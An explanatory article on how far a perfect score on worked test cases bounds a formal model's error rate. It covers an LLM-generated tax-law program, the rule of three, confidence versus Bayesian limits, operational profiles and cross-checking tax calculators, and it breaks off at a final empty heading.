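# What passing worked test cases shows about the error rate of a formal model

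## Formal models, worked cases and error rates

A formal model is a set of rules, in code or logic, that takes the facts of a situation and returns an answer, such as the tax a household owes or whether a person may have a permit. Tax software and government benefits systems are built around formal models, and engineers and scientists build them too. Builders usually check a model against test cases, which are situations whose correct answers somebody already knows. If the model gets them all right, the builders have learned something about how well it will do on later situations. How much they learn depends partly on statistics and partly on how people write and choose the test cases.

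Language models now write formal models too, by translating natural-language texts. This is called autoformalisation, and researchers are trying it in tax law, among other fields.

### One tax rule as code

US taxpayers may deduct state and local taxes from their federal taxable income, up to a limit. For 2025 the IRS, the federal tax agency, gives the limit as $40,000. It shrinks for people whose income (in a slightly modified sense) exceeds $500,000, though never below $10,000. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, print a version of this rule that their system generated, in which the limit falls by 30 cents for each dollar above the threshold. Leaving out married people who file separately, for whom every amount is half as large, the rule comes to three lines:

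```
cap       = 40,000 - 0.30 × max(0, income - 500,000)
cap       = max(cap, 10,000)
deduction = min(taxes paid, cap)
```

A worked case is a described situation together with the answer the model should give. For this rule, a case might describe an income of $550,000 and $45,000 in state and local taxes paid, and give $25,000 as the deduction. The answer key is the stored set of correct answers for a collection of cases, and the model passes a case when its output matches the key. A fault is a mistake in the model itself.

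The number of faults in a model is only loosely related to the number of cases it gets wrong, because a single fault can affect a few cases or nearly all of them. Suppose the programmer forgot the second line. The worked case above would still pass, because at an income of $550,000 the cap is $25,000 and the $10,000 floor doesn't apply. The omission matters only above $600,000, and even there only for people who paid more in state and local taxes than the reduced cap allows. If the programmer instead included the second line but typed "max" for "min" in the third, nearly everyone would get the wrong deduction, and the first case anyone tried would almost certainly fail.

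A formal model of a statute can easily contain an error that affects only a few cases. In *Catala*, a paper on a programming language for law, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) work through the US rule that exempts profit on the sale of a home. The exemption is capped at $250,000, or $500,000 for certain married couples. Several paragraphs later, the statute extends the higher limit to an unmarried person who sells within two years of a spouse's death, if the couple would have qualified just before the death. A programmer who missed that paragraph would produce a model that is right for most sellers and wrong for some recently widowed people with large gains. Merigoux and colleagues consider it typical of legal texts to put the general case first and the exceptions later. Mistakes can also affect many people. They note that an incorrect IRS implementation of the Covid-19 relief payments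 left nearly one million Americans with the wrong amount or nothing.

### The error rate

The situations for which a model gives a wrong answer make up its error region. Its error rate is the probability that a situation drawn at random from a stated population falls in that region. If situation s turns up with probability q(s), then

error rate = the sum of q(s) over every s in the error region.

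This formula defines the error rate over a population and does not include the number of faults. One fault may cause errors in half of all situations or one in a million, and ten faults may all cause errors in the same few. If leaving out the $10,000 floor makes the model wrong for one taxpayer in 500 across the country, its national error rate is 0.2%. For an accountant whose clients all earn over $700,000 and own expensive houses, the same code could be wrong nearly every time.

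The error rate also depends on what counts as one situation. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on calculating whole tax returns and compared the important lines with an answer key. The best model of that time got about 81% of the lines right, but it got every line right in only about 32% of the returns. A wrong figure early in a return carries through to later lines, and one wrong line makes the whole return count as wrong. Bock and colleagues call this every-line standard "strict". They also report a "lenient" score that allows differences of up to $5 per line, but they regard only the strict score as meaningful for filing.

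Unlike passing test cases, a proof that a model agrees with a reference program on every possible input covers every rare situation and doesn't require anyone to specify a population of cases. But it only establishes agreement with the reference, which a person or a machine had to write and which may itself contain errors. According to Bock and colleagues, the IRS maintains no tax engine that could serve as an official reference, so each software company has to build its own from the English text.

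### A perfect score on 51 tax returns

Han and colleagues set out to have language models do that building, which is slow by hand. They cite a cost of $16 million and more than two years for Direct File, the government's own filing system. Their method, Law&Order, treats each box on a tax form as a cell that holds either a fact about the taxpayer or a value computed from other cells. A script extracts the cells from the PDF, and each computed cell becomes an empty function. A language model then fills in the functions from the official filing instructions, writing in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The program runs to more than 10,000 lines and covers 26 federal and state forms.

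Han and colleagues' system then repairs the program using a repair set, which is a set of worked cases used to find and correct faults during building. Theirs came from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package. The system runs the program on these returns and compares every cell, including intermediate values, with the answer key, so it can trace a wrong total to the function that caused it. The language model rewrites that function, and the cycle repeats until every cell matches, for up to 20 rounds. The repair set is small, with at most two inputs per form for tax year 2024.

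The final test used a held-out set, which is a set of worked cases that the builders keep back until the model is finished and then use only to evaluate it. The set was the 51 TaxCalcBench returns, which Bock and colleagues had drawn from their company's tests of its own tax engine. Han and colleagues state that the returns played no part in generation or repair. The separation is slightly less clean than this, because the repair prompt names TaxCalcBench and includes a note that the reference code rounds to whole dollars only on that benchmark's inputs. The note gives away no answers, but it shows that whoever wrote the prompt knew something about the benchmark.

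With GPT-6, OpenAI's current flagship, the resulting program computed every evaluated cell of every return correctly for tax years 2024 and 2025. When GPT-6 worked out the 2025 returns directly, without a program, it got 38% of them right, or 66% with web search. The table gives the strict share of correct returns for the three language models that Han and colleagues tested on both years. "Direct translation" means one pass with no repair, and "self-debugging" means that the language model revises the program using execution feedback, without being pointed to a particular cell.

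| Language model | Tax year | Direct translation | Self-debugging | Law&Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 2024 | 100% | 86.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 | 2025 | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2024 | 29.4% | 72.5% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2025 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2024 | 92.2% | 76.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2025 | 52.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |

For 2024, GPT-6 had a perfect score before any repair, so the repair loop did not contribute to that result. The GPT-5.5 row for the same year is a real example of one fault with a very large error region. Its Law&Order program got 91.4% of cells right but only 35.3% of returns. Han and colleagues attribute this mainly to a single cell, Line 35a of the main tax form, which holds the refund, so every return with a refund was wrong.

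The abstract reports 100% on 51 held-out returns, but its comparison of 66% with 100% looks like 33 of 50 against 40 of 40. The 2024 percentages fit a total of 51 returns: 35.3% is 18 of 51, 86.3% is 44 of 51 and 92.2% is 47 of 51. The 2025 scores of 17.5% and 52.5% are impossible with 51 returns but match 7 of 40 and 21 of 40, and every 2025 score for a generated program is a multiple of one fortieth. The 2025 scores without a program are multiples of one fiftieth.

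Han and colleagues describe a 51-case test set for both 2024 and 2025 but do not explain why eleven returns are missing from the 2025 results. The omission could be harmless, but if those returns were dropped because the generated programs could not process them, they should count as failures. The 2025 answers also need a separate source, because the set that Bock and colleagues published contains only 2024 returns. The 2024 result, 51 passes in 51 cases, is safer to reason from.

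### What the 51 returns reached

Han and colleagues also measured how much of the tax forms their test cases exercised. For 2024, the held-out returns reached 98.6% of the cells but only 73.1% of the branches, while the repair set reached 94.6% of the cells and 44.0% of the branches. A branch is one of the alternative paths a program can take at a decision point, and it counts as reached if at least one case takes it. In the deduction rule above, a return with an income of $80,000 runs all three lines, so the cell counts as covered, but the return doesn't test what happens above $500,000 or at the floor. The held-out returns left more than a quarter of the branches untested. GPT-6 may well have got those branches right, but the 51 passes are not direct evidence that it did.

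Even these coverage figures may overstate how much of the generated code the test covers. Han and colleagues describe the held-out set as a mix of federal and state returns, while Bock and colleagues, who made it, describe it as federal-only and fairly simple. Twelve of the 26 forms are state forms, and they hold 720 of the 1,019 generated cells in the paper's inventory. Unless Han and colleagues added state returns, the coverage percentages can refer only to the federal part, and most of the generated code was untested despite the perfect score.

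To go beyond test cases, Han and colleagues also drew 50 cells at random from the program Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and compared each with a reference implementation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to produce either a formal proof that the cell and its reference always agree or an input on which they differ. It proved agreement for 43 cells and found a differing input for the other seven. On inspection, six of the seven differences were mistakes by Opus 5.5. In the seventh, the reference was wrong because it gave qualifying widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the tax instructions specify $200,000.

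This comparison used the programs that Opus 5.5 wrote under Law&Order, which got 92.2% of returns right for 2024 and 85.0% for 2025. Han and colleagues report no such comparison for the GPT-6 version, which had the perfect score. Six of the 50 cells, or 12%, were faulty, yet Opus 5.5 got about 98% of cell values right on the held-out returns in both years. Part of the gap may come from the sample, which included state forms. Part of it surely arises because a faulty cell can return the right value most of the time. In the Virginia form, for example, the Opus 5.5 code looks for the taxpayer's and spouse's dates of birth under labels that lack a colon, never finds them, and so never counts either person as 65 or older. This error doesn't affect single people under 65 or couples in which both are under 65.

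GPT-6 also makes mistakes of this kind. An appendix to the paper includes GPT-6's code for Schedule 1-A, a form new in 2025 that covers deductions for tips and overtime, among other things. Both deductions shrink by $100 for each $1,000 of income above a threshold, which is $150,000 for most people. On the IRS's draft form, taxpayers round the number of thousands down, and the final version calculates the deductions in the same way, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *New Schedule 1-A for tips, OT, car loans, and senior deductions published*. GPT-6's code rounds up, as it does for the car-loan deduction on the same form, where rounding up is correct. A single waiter with an income of $150,500 and $5,000 in qualified tips should be able to deduct the full $5,000, but the code allows only $4,900.

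Han and colleagues do not say whether the printed code belongs to the version that scored 100% for 2025. If it does, the fault went undetected in both the repair set and the held-out returns. That would not be surprising, because it affects only people who have tips or overtime and an income above the threshold. The 2024 result is still 51 passes and no failures, but on the usual statistical assumptions, that is consistent with an error rate of up to nearly 6%.

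## The rule of three and the premises it needs

The figure of nearly 6% comes from a short calculation that doctors and engineers have used for decades. It needs only the number of passes and some assumptions about where the cases came from.

### How a run of passes limits the error rate

A formal model always gives the same answer for the same situation, so its error rate, p, is a probability only because the case is chosen at random. Choosing a case is like drawing a ball from an urn that holds more balls for more common situations.

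One random case therefore passes with probability 1 − p. If the tester puts the ball back, shakes the urn and draws again, the next case passes with the same probability, whatever happened before. The probability that all n cases pass is

P(n passes) = (1 − p)^n.

A model with an error rate of 1% has about a 60% chance of passing all 51 cases. The chance is 36% at an error rate of 2%, 4.3% at 6%, and about 0.5% at 10%. So 51 straight passes would be unremarkable at an error rate of 2% but very surprising at 10%.

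Turning this into a limit requires a decision about how much surprise is too much. By convention, the cut-off is 5%. The 95% upper bound after n passes is the error rate at which a perfect score would have had exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 51 this gives 5.7%. A model with any higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 51 cases.

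The rule of three is that after n independent random cases with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the error rate p is about 3/n. The exact bound solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the bound becomes about 4.6/n.

| Passes, no failures | 95% bound, exact | 95% bound, 3/n | 99% bound, exact |
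|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 36.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 20.6% |
| 51 | 5.7% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 0.15% |

The rule of three always slightly overestimates the bound, and the gap shrinks as n grows. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many passes. Getting the 95% bound below 5% takes 59 passes, and getting it below 1% takes 299.

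Putting 0.95 into the formula where 0.05 belongs is an easy mistake. For 51 passes it gives 0.1%, but a model with that error rate would have a 95% chance of a perfect score, so 0.1% is not an upper limit. Browne made this mistake in a letter to a statistics journal, printed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (2002), although the other figures in his letter follow from the correct formula. He proposes the shortcut 3/(n + 1.7), which is more accurate than 3/n and gives 5.7% for 51 passes.

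If the model fails a case, the same reasoning applies, but the tester now asks how likely the model was to do this well or better. With one failure, the bound is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05,

where the second term is the probability of exactly one failure. This has no neat solution, but for large n the answer is about 4.7/n. After two failures it is about 6.3/n. One failure in 51 cases would raise the exact bound from 5.7% to 9.0%, and two would raise it to 11.8%.

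### From operating theatres to reactors

The rule became known through medicine. Louis published a note on the problem in a statistics journal in 1981, and two years later Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002), the article that prompted Browne's letter, revisits one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples. About 15 in every 10,000 patients have a serious reaction to the standard contrast agent, which radiologists use to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one. The result isn't much evidence that the new agent is safer, either, because there is a 78% chance that 167 patients given the old agent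 would have no serious reactions.

As keyhole surgery spread in the 1990s, some surgeons reported series of operations with no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) examined well-known published series of appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which included a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The 95% upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on a single series like these.

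Software engineers were doing similar calculations by then. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas for programs that have passed every random test, including a way to adjust the estimate when the tester's assumptions about the inputs change. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real application, the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility company wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. That takes 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure, and the plan was to run 5,000. If the software had failed once, the same bound would have required 6,636 in total.

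### What "95% confidence" means

The calculation gives the probability of 51 passes at an assumed error rate, not the probability of an error rate given the passes. It therefore doesn't show that there is a 95% probability that this model's error rate is below 5.7%.

The 95% describes how the procedure performs over repeated use. Someone who tests many models this way, and computes the bound from each model's number of failures, will set the bound below the true error rate at most 5% of the time. Suppose 1,000 models each have a true error rate of 10%, and each is tested on its own 51 random cases. About five pass every case and get a bound of 5.7%, and about 26 fail once and get a bound of 9.0%. Both bounds are too low. The other 969 or so fail at least twice and get bounds that are correctly above 10%. The bound is therefore wrong for about 31 models in 1,000, which is within the 5% limit,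 but those 31 include every model with a perfect score.

Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 models are flawless and the other 990 have an error rate of 10%. All ten flawless models pass, along with about five of the others, so about a third of the models with perfect scores have an error rate above the stated bound. If most of the 1,000 were flawless, almost none of those that passed would be above it. The probability that a particular model is below its bound therefore depends on the mix of error rates among the models before testing, which the formula doesn't include.

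Specialists blur this distinction too. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, a guide for engineers assessing safety software, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) explain 95% confidence as a more than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its target. Littlewood was more careful in his earlier reactor paper with Wright, which applies the probability to the bounds one might have computed, not to the unknown failure rate.

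Statistics packages often report a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. With no failures the lower end is zero, so the upper end is a 97.5% bound, not a 95% one, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. For 51 passes, that bound is 7.0%.

### A probability for this model

To say how probable it is that this model's error rate is below some limit, one needs a prior, which is a statement of how probable each error rate was before the tests. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the results. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n passes, the updated probability density is

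(n + 1) × (1 − p)^n,

and 95% of the probability lies below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)). Jovanovic and Levy published the shortcut for this in 1997, and it is 3/(n + 1). For 51 passes the exact limit is 5.6%, almost the same as before. In fact Littlewood and Wright prove that the two methods always differ by exactly one test, even when there have been failures. For the reactor, the Bayesian calculation requires 4,602 clean runs instead of 4,603.

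Someone who holds the uniform prior can therefore say with 95% probability that the error rate is below 5.6%. But hardly anybody holds that prior, which puts half its weight on error rates above 50%, a strange belief about a tax program that its builders thought worth testing. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, puts more weight near 0 and 100%, and after 51 passes its 95% limit is about 3.7%. Winkler and colleagues show that priors of this family can make the limit as close to zero as one likes. The choice among such priors usually hardly matters, because the data outweigh it, but a record with no failures gives little information about how close to zero the rate is. They advise building the prior from what one knows, such as evidence about how the model was made.

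The uniform prior does give a quick sense of what lies ahead. After n passes, the probability that the next N random cases also pass is

(n + 1) / (n + N + 1).

After 51 passes, the chance of another 51 in a row is only about a half. The US Federal Highway Administration's handbook *Software Reliability* (2004) uses this reasoning to warn that if runs after deployment outnumber test runs by 1,000 to one, the probability of at least one failure is about 0.999. It recommends releasing software in stages, so that each stage serves as a test for the next, larger one.

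If the failure rate is at most 3/n, another n cases will produce at most three failures on average, but the actual number varies and can be higher. People also misuse the rule of three by treating three as a limit on the actual number, which *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* identifies as an error. Under the uniform prior, the 95% limit for another 51 cases is four failures.

Treating the bound as if it were the error rate can do more harm. Littlewood and Wright call it dangerously misleading to assume that the reactor software fails exactly once in 1,000 demands because 99% sounds like near certainty. The bound also doesn't show how high the failure rate could be if the bound is wrong. A high figure isn't always the cautious one, because overstating a test's false-positive rate makes a real illness look less likely. The newborn daughter of Smith, one of Winkler's co-authors,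 was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. She did have the disorder, but using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate put the chance of that at less than 2%. Using the average false-positive rate from a prior based on expert advice put it at about 5%.

### The argument in full

Confidence bounds and Bayesian limits both depend on the formula (1 − p)^n, which holds only under certain conditions. The full argument follows, with what goes wrong when each premise is false.

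1. **The tester draws the cases at random from the situations in which people will use the model.** Otherwise the bound applies to whatever population the cases did come from, where the error rate may be quite different.
2. **The cases are independent of one another.** If passing one case makes passing the next more likely, n cases contain less evidence than n separate draws, and 3/n is too low.
3. **Nobody adjusted the model to the cases.** If somebody did, the model may pass them however often it fails elsewhere, and (1 − p)^n is no longer the probability of a perfect score.
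4. **A pass means that the model's answer is correct.** If wrong answers sometimes pass, the run may include failures that nobody counted, and the usual confidence in the bound is too high, as Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, found.

Therefore, with 95% confidence, the model's error rate in use is at most about 3/n.

Ladkin and Littlewood read such conditions very strictly. They insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in the test record, not just a similar one. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which the normal function stops working. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and maintenance runs would not normally appear in the record of use. If a new customer's inputs match that record except that they occasionally include this combination,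 the customer will see failures that nobody could have predicted from past successes, however many there were.

The independence premise also limits what a tester may count as a case. Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* uses typos in a book as its example, and a reader asked why 200 clean sentences should give the same bound as 200 clean pages. Cook answered that the first bounds the chance of a typo in a sentence and the second the chance of one on a page. A tester could similarly count each line of 51 tax returns as a case and get a much smaller number, but it would be a bound on wrong lines, not wrong returns. It would also require the lines to be independent, which they are not, because many lines on a return are calculated from earlier ones.

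For the reactor software, the premises were at least plausible. The utility had a simulator, and the parties agreed that it could generate emergencies in the proportions expected in real use and that someone could tell correctly, each time, whether the software had responded as it should. Littlewood and Wright call independence a reasonable idealisation here, because real emergencies would be far apart and the system would probably keep no memory of the last one after a restart. The 51 tax returns, by contrast, came from a company's tests of its own software. A larger collection from the same source would lower the bound but would not make any of the premises truer.

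## Sampling from the situations the model will meet

To draw cases at random from the situations in which people will use a model, a tester needs to know what those situations are and how often each occurs. Software engineers call a list of situations and their frequencies an operational profile. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) sets out a systematic way to develop one. In a teaching example from Musa (1999), 18% of a phone service's operations are voice calls answered by a customer who has no pager, 17% are unanswered voice calls to such a customer, 15% are faxes, and other operations make up the rest.

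A profile for a tax model might begin with single people who have only wages, then married couples with children and one self-employed parent.

### Testing from a profile

The tester lists the kinds of situation, estimates how often each occurs, draws cases in those proportions, finds the correct answer to each case, and counts the model's failures. Most of the difficulty is in the middle steps.

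To draw realistic test cases, a tester needs to know how often facts occur together, as well as how common each one is. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency, gives the example of a program that reads descriptions of hospital patients, of whom 45% are male and 10% are pregnant. If the tester draws sex and pregnancy separately, 4.5% of the test patients will be pregnant men. Similarly, a tax tester who draws age and pension income separately will get toddlers with pensions and too few of the ordinary combinations.

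A random sample can also miss a rare kind of case. If 1% of returns include the sale of a home, there is a 60% chance that 51 random returns include none. Strigini and Littlewood therefore mention a common recommendation to fix the number of cases of each kind in proportion to its frequency, and to draw at random only within each kind. The 95% upper bound still holds, because for a given overall error rate, sampling this way never makes a perfect score more likely than drawing all the cases at random.

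Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) point out in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown, so the correct answers for the reactor software were easy to find. For a tax return drawn at random, somebody has to work out the correct answer from the law. Published worked examples already have answers, but people usually write them to explain a rule rather than sampling them from the situations the model will meet.

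According to Strigini and Littlewood, Musa put the average effort of developing the profile at about two person-months for a project with ten developers, 100,000 lines of code and an 18-month schedule.

### One rule with three error rates

Suppose a model decides whether a year is a leap year with one line:

```
leap = (year is divisible by 4)
```

A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not. The code has one fault, and its error rate depends only on which years people ask about.

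| Years the model meets, all equally often | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1901 to 2099 | none | 0% |
| A full 400-year cycle | 3 in 400 | 0.75% |
| 1900 only | all | 100% |

A payroll program could use this line for decades without an error. If one in ten queries to an archive concerned 1900 and the rest concerned 1901 to 2099, the same line would be wrong 10% of the time. The error rate therefore depends on both the model and the profile.

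If the tester draws 51 years at random from the full cycle, the probability of missing the fault is 0.9925^51, or about 0.68. A 95% chance of catching it takes 398 draws. If the tester draws only from 1901 to 2099, no number of draws will reveal the fault. That result is right for the payroll program, but it would badly mislead someone testing the model for use in the archive.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, use a similar example to attack the whole statistical approach. Their imaginary program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then fail the next day. The rule of three would give an upper limit on the failure rate of about one hour in 11,700, but the true rate over a four-year cycle is one hour in 1,461, eight times that limit.

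The rule of three fails here because 35,040 consecutive hours are not a random sample of the cycle. The same number of hours drawn at random from all four years would include about 24 from the leap day. The example does support Daniels and Tudor's more practical complaint that it's very hard to identify everything a program depends on in its environment. A tester who never thought of the date as an input would have no reason to sample it.

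### What a mismatch costs

No test profile will match use exactly, so it helps to know how much a given mismatch matters. Let t_i be the share of test cases of kind i, u_i the share of that kind in use, and e_i the model's error rate within the kind. Then

error rate in testing = the sum of t_i × e_i
error rate in use = the sum of u_i × e_i.

Suppose no kind is more than r times as frequent in use as in testing, so that u_i ≤ r × t_i for every i. Each term of the second sum is then at most r times the matching term of the first, and so

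error rate in use ≤ r × error rate in testing.

If home sales make up 2% of the test returns but 10% of an accountant's returns, and no other kind's share grows by as large a factor, then r is 5, and the bound of 5.7% from 51 passes becomes nearly 29%. The error rate reaches r times the testing rate only if all the errors are in the kinds whose share grew by the full factor r, but a perfect score doesn't show where the errors are. The formula also assumes that each kind has the same mix of situations in testing and in use. If that isn't true, the tester has to divide the kinds more finely.

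If the tests omit a kind that occurs in use, t_i is zero and no value of r works. The model could then make no errors in testing and still be wrong in use every time that kind occurs. The hidden maintenance mode that Ladkin and Littlewood describe is an example. The formula shows that their condition can be relaxed if the tester accepts a higher bound. The tests then have to include every kind that occurs in use, and r has to be small. But the tester still has to know every kind, and the customer in their example did not.

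Bishop and Povyakalo carry this through to the confidence bound. If the model passes n_i tests of each kind i, their conservative 95% bound on the error rate in use is

3 × the largest value of u_i / n_i.

When the tests match use, every u_i / n_i equals 1/n, where n is the total number of tests, and the formula reduces to the rule of three. They illustrate a mismatch with 3,000 tests of five kinds:

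| Kind | Tests passed | Share of tests | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% |

If use had matched the tests, the bound on the error rate would have been 0.1%. But kind 3 is 51 times as common in use as in testing, so the bound rises to 5.1%, about what 59 tests drawn from the mix of cases in use would have given. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, because six passes are consistent with an error rate of up to 39% within kind 3, which makes up 10.2% of use.

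A fairly modest amount of extra testing would remedy this. Another 300 passes on kind 3 alone would lower the bound to about 0.22%. Another 300 on every kind, which is 50% more testing in total, would return the bound to 0.1%. Bishop and Povyakalo recommend this sort of extra testing for rare kinds whose frequency is uncertain.

Padding adds more tests when the tester knows almost nothing about the frequencies. Suppose there are 20 kinds, and the tester knows only that none accounts for more than 20% of use. By their formula, bounding the error rate at 1% with 95% confidence then takes 60 passes on each kind, or 1,200 in total, compared with 299 for a known profile.

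The same formula works for parts of a program, with the share of use replaced by the average number of times that one run executes the part. It gives no limit for a branch that people will use but no test has reached. The 51 returns left more than a quarter of the branches in the 2024 tax program untested, though some of those may be branches that no taxpayer ever needs.

### Building a profile from records

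Tax is one of the easier fields to sample from, because tax authorities already hold records of real situations. The IRS has released public-use files, which are samples of individual tax returns altered to protect privacy. The 2010 file has 159,791 records drawn from 142.9 million returns, according to the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that forecasts the effects of US policy. The 2011 file includes sources of income, deductions, credits, filing status and number of dependents, according to Tax Foundation (2026).

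A tester can draw records from such a file and run the model on them, and the facts in each record will already belong together. The tester should draw each record in proportion to the number of returns it represents. Some surveys deliberately include extra wealthy households, so a tester who ignored these proportions would test the model mainly on the rich.

But these files leave out people who didn't file a return. They are also old. Tax Foundation still uses the 2011 file as the main data source for its tax model. Each record contains only the items on that year's forms. A 2011 return has no line for the 2025 deduction for tips, so sampling from the file would never have turned up the waiter whose deduction GPT-6's code gets wrong.

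Analysts fill these gaps by adjusting old records to look like the current population and estimating, or imputing, the missing facts. The Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026) shows that how well this works depends on the rule. Both models it compares start from the 2015 public-use file. They estimate that cutting every ordinary income tax rate by two percentage points would reduce revenue over ten years by $2,894 billion and $2,927 billion, respectively. For raising the deduction for owners of certain businesses from 20% to 25%, the estimates are $199 billion and $67 billion.

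That deduction began after 2015, and the file doesn't directly report the business information needed to calculate it, so both teams had to impute it. Dollar amounts don't measure how often people claim the deduction, but the two teams evidently disagree a great deal about the people who claim it, despite having the same data. A tester who sampled from either team's records would have a sound profile of wage earners, but the profile of business owners would be largely a guess.

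Surveys can include people who never file a return, but they often lack the details needed to apply tax rules, and a household may contain more than one taxpayer. Linking survey answers to tax records helps. Meyer, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *The Accuracy of Tax Imputations*, did this to get accurate figures for income and payroll taxes, then compared them with estimates made from survey answers alone.

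To test a benefits model, the tester needs rejected applications as well as cases from the agency's list of current recipients. The agency approved everyone on that list, so a model that wrongly approves people could pass every case drawn from it. If the public will use the model to check whether they qualify, the profile should also include people who have never applied.

### Comparing tax calculators on random records

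A sample of records provides situations to test but no reliable answers to check the model against. Working out thousands of tax bills by hand is impractical, so developers often run a second calculator on the same records and investigate wherever its results differ from the model's.

TAXSIM is a long-established US tax calculator from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Developers of the Policy Simulation Library's *Tax-Calculator*, an open-source program, compare it with TAXSIM on large samples of randomly generated taxpayers. *TAXSIM-35 Validation, "a" files* (jdebacker, 2023) lists the differences for the simplest sample of returns. The developers then looked for the causes.

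| Tax year | Records that differed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 and 2018 | None by more than $1 of tax | |
| 2019 | 1, by $196 | TAXSIM gave a credit to someone too young for it |
| 2020 | 133 in a pandemic relief credit | Errors in TAXSIM, or different inputs |
| 2020 | 9 in the earned income tax credit, by up to $76 | A wrong figure in Tax-Calculator |
| 2021 | 502 in a child credit, by up to $12,500 | The programs define this output differently |
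| 2021 | 104 in total tax, by up to $2,500 | None remained after the developers included another credit |

The discussion doesn't give the sample size, so these counts can't be turned into error rates. They do show that the method found faults in both programs. They also show that disagreement jumped in 2020 and 2021, when Congress had just added pandemic relief and changed the child credit.

The single difference for 2019 involved a 19-year-old with no children. At that time the earned income tax credit, which goes to low-paid workers, excluded childless people under 25. According to Tax-Calculator's list of explained differences, TAXSIM did not apply this age limit, so the fault affected every childless worker under 25 who met the other conditions. This was more serious than a single difference suggests, because only one such person appeared in the sample while many real taxpayers are young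 people in low-paid jobs. Even when a sample is generated at random, the tester has to check that its proportions resemble those of the people who will use the model.

ALI-Tax-Analyzer is a model of Albania's personal income tax. Its developers compared it with an existing Excel model on 9,196 individuals. The Excel model left out gains on property and taxed the top band of employment income at 36% when the rate was 23%. When the developers copied both flaws into their own model, the two models' results differed at most slightly for each individual. Without the flaws, their model estimated revenue at 11.6 billion lekë, so the Excel model had overestimated it by almost 35%.

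If 9,196 random records produced no disagreement between the calculators, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on their rate of disagreement at about 0.03%. The error rate could still be higher, because both calculators can be wrong in the same way. The Albanian result is even weaker evidence, because the developers had already worked out the flaws and copied them.

Regular comparison also makes two programs less independent. OSPC, a policy centre that worked on Tax-Calculator, said that checking results record by record helped its own team and TAXSIM's find differences and make improvements. These corrections benefit users, but they make later agreement between the programs weaker evidence that either is right. The overlap is growing. PolicyEngine, which makes another open-source calculator, reports a three-way comparison with TAXSIM and models from the Federal Reserve Bank of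 Atlanta. It is also building TAXSIM's successor with the cooperation of TAXSIM's author, according to the program's NBER page.

Real tax returns provide a different check, because they contain the tax that people calculated for themselves. NBER's *SAS tax calculator* describes a comparison with confidential returns that IRS editors had corrected, limited to people with incomes between -$1 million and $1 million. A difference can come from the calculator, the taxpayer or the editor, or from two definitions of the same quantity. In the public version of the data, it can also come from changes made to protect privacy. According to NBER's *Weak Test of Accuracy*, these changes could explain most discrepancies, which makes any real programming errors hard to find.

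### When the profile goes out of date

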